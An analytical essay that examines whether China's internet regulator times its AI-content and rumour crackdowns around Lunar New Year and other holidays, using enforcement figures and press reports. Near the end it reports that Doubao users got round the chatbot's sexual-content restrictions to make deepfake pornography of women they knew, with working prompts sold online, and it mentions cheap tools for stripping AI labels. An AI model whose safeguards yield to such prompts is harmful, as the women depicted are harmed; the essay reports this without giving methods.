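ChinaTalk wrote that the CAC learned to time its moves. If so, it had learned to do this by January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Since then, the timing has not shifted steadily towards or away from Lunar New Year's Day.

### The audience as a risk

The CAC's stated reason hardly changes from year to year. In 2022 it wanted a "healthy, festive and harmonious online environment", especially for children, according to Euronews (2022). In 2025 the phrase was "joyous and harmonious", and in 2026 it was "festive, peaceful, and positive".

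The CAC's choice of targets suggests a more practical concern. Its 2026 targets included rumours about the travel rush, supplies in the shops and emergencies. A rumour does more harm when more people read it, and more still when they are about to do something that depends on whether it is true. In May, a false story that snow had closed the main railway line out of Guangzhou would give few people a reason to act. Just before Lunar New Year, when the railways carry more than 13 million passengers a day, the same story could send crowds to the wrong station.

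Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told Global Times in 2022 that online fraud might also rise during the holiday because criminals could disguise it as red envelopes. A message offering free money looks less suspicious on New Year's Eve than at other times of the year, because people expect gifts of money then. In 2025 the CAC also told companies not to use algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same goods, a practice that matters more when many people are booking travel and buying presents.

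On this view, the CAC has to act before the holiday because the audience is about to grow. ChinaTalk also predicts this timing, but because more people will hear about the penalties. The CAC seems to worry mainly that people might believe a rumour, join a quarrel or lose money.

The CAC's idea of a risk is very broad, however, and some of what it wants to suppress may be true. China abandoned its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, and the 2023 holiday fell during the outbreak that followed. *China announces lunar new year censorship crackdown to silence Covid ‘rumours’* (Davidson, 2023) reports that the forecasting firm Airfinity estimated more than 600,000 people had died, ten times the official figure. Sixth Tone reported that the CAC told people not to invent stories about outbreaks or being infected, saying this would prevent "social panic". Hundreds of millions of people were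 about to travel, and doctors expected infections to rise in the countryside. False reports could have caused panic, but platforms ordered to prevent "gloomy sentiments" might also have deleted accurate reports from villages with too few hospital beds.

The 2026 campaign against posts about "fear of marriage" had a political aim and little to do with false information, even if some of the posts were written to attract clicks. The government wants people to have more children, and the CAC was trying to stop a mood from spreading. AFP noted that every New Year, relatives question young people about marriage and children, and young people complain about it online. The holiday therefore produces both the complaints and the readers for them.

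It is also unclear how much harmful content increases at New Year. The public filed 22.146 million reports of illegal or harmful content in January 2026, 30.9 percent more than in January 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In January of this year, a total of 22.146 million cases* (2026). Yet January 2025 included New Year's Eve and the week before it, while January 2026 ended more than two weeks before the holiday. If New Year caused a very large surge, January 2025 should have had more reports. Reports may be growing fast enough from year to year to hide a smaller surge, and monthly figures for several years would show whether they are.

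The CAC's instructions are better evidence that it sees the audience as a risk. In 2026 it told platforms to set up special teams, add staff and carry out more inspections during the nine-day break. Jiang reported that it wanted them to watch the places where most people would see a post, including the first screen of each app, trending lists, pop-up alerts and comment sections. Most users would never hear about these instructions and, if they worked, would just see fewer unpleasant posts.

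The timing of the results also suggests that the regulator was not seeking a holiday audience. Platforms' results and typical cases from the 2025 campaign came out on 13 February, nine days after the holiday ended, when most people had gone back to work. A regulator seeking an audience would most want people to read about these punishments.

### Whether the CAC saves its penalties for holidays

The labelling penalties of February 2026 fit ChinaTalk's claim better than the clean-up does. Nothing in them depended on the holiday, so the CAC could probably have announced them in January or March. It announced them on the day it opened the holiday campaign, which looks like a warning to anyone planning to post unlabelled AI videos over New Year. If so, the CAC was using publicity deliberately, but to prevent trouble.

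That Thursday was not an ideal day to publicize the penalties. Most people still had two working days left after it, and the news had to compete with the CAC's own campaign and that day's new AI models, including Seedance 2.0. The campaign interested foreign reporters because it aimed to stop people complaining about marriage.

The rest of the year is a fairer test, so the table lists the CAC's main announcements about AI content from February to September 2026. It probably misses some.

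| News came out | What the CAC did | Public holiday within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Penalised 13,421 accounts over AI labels and had 543,000 items removed | Lunar New Year |
| By 7 March | Removed nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts | None |
| 28 April | Punished three AI services over labels | Labour Day |
| 30 April | Opened a four-month campaign against AI misuse | Labour Day |
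| By 2 May | Removed more than 98,000 accounts over AI labels | Labour Day |
| 12 May | Reported 520,000 misleading short videos removed since January | None |
| 9 June | Penalised several accounts for false military stories | None |
| 2 September | Reported 5.61 million items removed in the four-month campaign | None |
| 15 September | Published enforcement cases, one on AI labels | None |

The March figures come from the OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its machine-written summary doesn't include the name of the campaign that produced the figures. They could well come from the holiday campaign, which was due to end around 12 March. If so, the CAC again published its results after the audience had gone back to work.

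The best evidence for ChinaTalk's claim outside Lunar New Year comes from late April. On Tuesday 28 April, three days before the Labour Day holiday, the CAC announced that it had punished CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). ByteDance makes all three. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that the measures included warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for individual staff. This was arguably a more serious step than February's, because the CAC targeted companies that provide the tools rather than people who post the results.

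Two days later the CAC opened its four-month campaign. Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) that officials would also check whether developers had registered their large models and whether their training data was secure. The authorities then removed more than seven times as many accounts as the CAC had penalised in February, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That entry, also machine-written, is dated 2 May, during the May Day holiday.

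Officials may have made three announcements within a few days of Labour Day to reach a holiday audience, or to finish work before the break. The CAC's yearly schedule is a simpler explanation for the campaign itself, since the CAC had also run one at the same time a year earlier. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the Shanghai branch had been enforcing a national campaign against AI misuse since late April 2025 and removed more than 820,000 posts by mid-June. The CAC usually publishes its plan for the year's campaigns in February or March, so a campaign that needs a few more weeks of preparation would be ready in late April even without a holiday.

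The other announcements didn't come near holidays. In March, the CAC told 12 large platforms to test and improve their tools for labelling short videos, according to Yicai Global (2026). On 12 May, it reported that 520,000 videos had been deleted and more than 68,000 accounts penalised since January, so the totals must include some of the weeks before New Year. The CAC could have reported the early penalties in February, which suggests it didn't want a holiday audience for every penalty.

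The June penalties were for stories that damaged the army's image. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes one about a pregnant woman whose husband had supposedly died on a military mission. The story's author had invented her to gain followers. As a whole, the CAC's September cases were not aimed at a family audience. They covered matters such as weak passwords, facial recognition and AI labelling. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, thought companies should pay particular attention to the labelling.

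The largest figures came out on 2 September. Over the four-month campaign, authorities across China removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces* (2026). That is ten times as many items as in February, although the campaign covered more kinds of offence, including violent content and harm to children. The CAC reported the total within days of the campaign's end, though it could have waited four weeks and announced it just before the National Day holiday.

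The CAC also targets the holiday campaign's subjects at other times of year. On 22 September 2025, it opened a two-month campaign against content that incites "negative emotions", the China Media Project reported. That campaign began about a week before National Day but ran until late November. Five months after it started, the CAC put the same problem at the top of its list for Lunar New Year.

### How much 543,000 items is

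ChinaTalk called the 543,000 items "a drop in the ocean" given the size of the Chinese internet. The available figures support this. In the first four months of the labelling rules, large AI services including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen labelled more than 150 billion items, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), though most were probably private chatbot answers. Social media platforms labelled 220 million items, which is a better comparison because other people could see them. The CAC's campaign removed about one item for every 400 that platforms labelled.

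Nobody knows how much AI content has no label, which is the figure that matters, because platforms can count the labels they have applied but not the fakes they have missed. Removing a label is cheap. Xinhua's reporters found tools for 9.9 yuan, along with custom services costing thousands. People also strip out a file's metadata, convert the file several times or repost it on a platform with weaker detection.

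The CAC removed about 40 items for each account it penalised, which suggests that it was catching people who posted a lot. That makes the penalties look a little more substantial, because stopping one person who posts fake disaster videos every day may do more good than deleting one video each from 40 people who forgot a label. But the CAC didn't say how many of these accounts it closed permanently, and their owners may have opened new ones.

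Weak enforcement could give the CAC a better reason to want publicity than the one ChinaTalk suggested. If the CAC catches only a small fraction of offenders, it has to make the others believe they might be next, so they need to hear about the penalties. This would explain why it published the February total just before people had nine days to make and share AI videos. But the same reasoning applies in September, so it is a reason to publicise penalties at any time of year rather than to wait for New Year.

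The complaints about Doubao are more damaging than the small numbers. On New Year's Eve, while Doubao appeared on screen at the Gala, the feminist group 自由娜拉NORA published an investigation into the chatbot's use for deepfake pornography. ChinaTalk reported the group's finding that users could easily get round Doubao's restrictions on sexual content. Whole channels on the messaging app Telegram contained explicit images that Doubao users, apparently men and boys, had made of female relatives and acquaintances. The group said it had complained repeatedly to the CAC, and that neither the CAC nor ByteDance had responded.

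China blocks Telegram, so the CAC has little power over what appears there. But it regulates Doubao, and some people were selling working prompts on Chinese shopping sites. The CAC's rules on AI content prohibit this kind of harm, which was happening on the country's most popular chatbot during a campaign meant to protect people online. The case would have strongly appealed to a regulator looking for attention on New Year's Eve. A regulator trying to reduce harm also had good reason to act, although the CAC's holiday instructions concentrated on what many people would see, and these images circulated out of public view.

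The CAC said in September that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's chatbot had tightened their checks on training data and on what the chatbots generate. Xinhua's report of the announcement doesn't mention the group's complaints.
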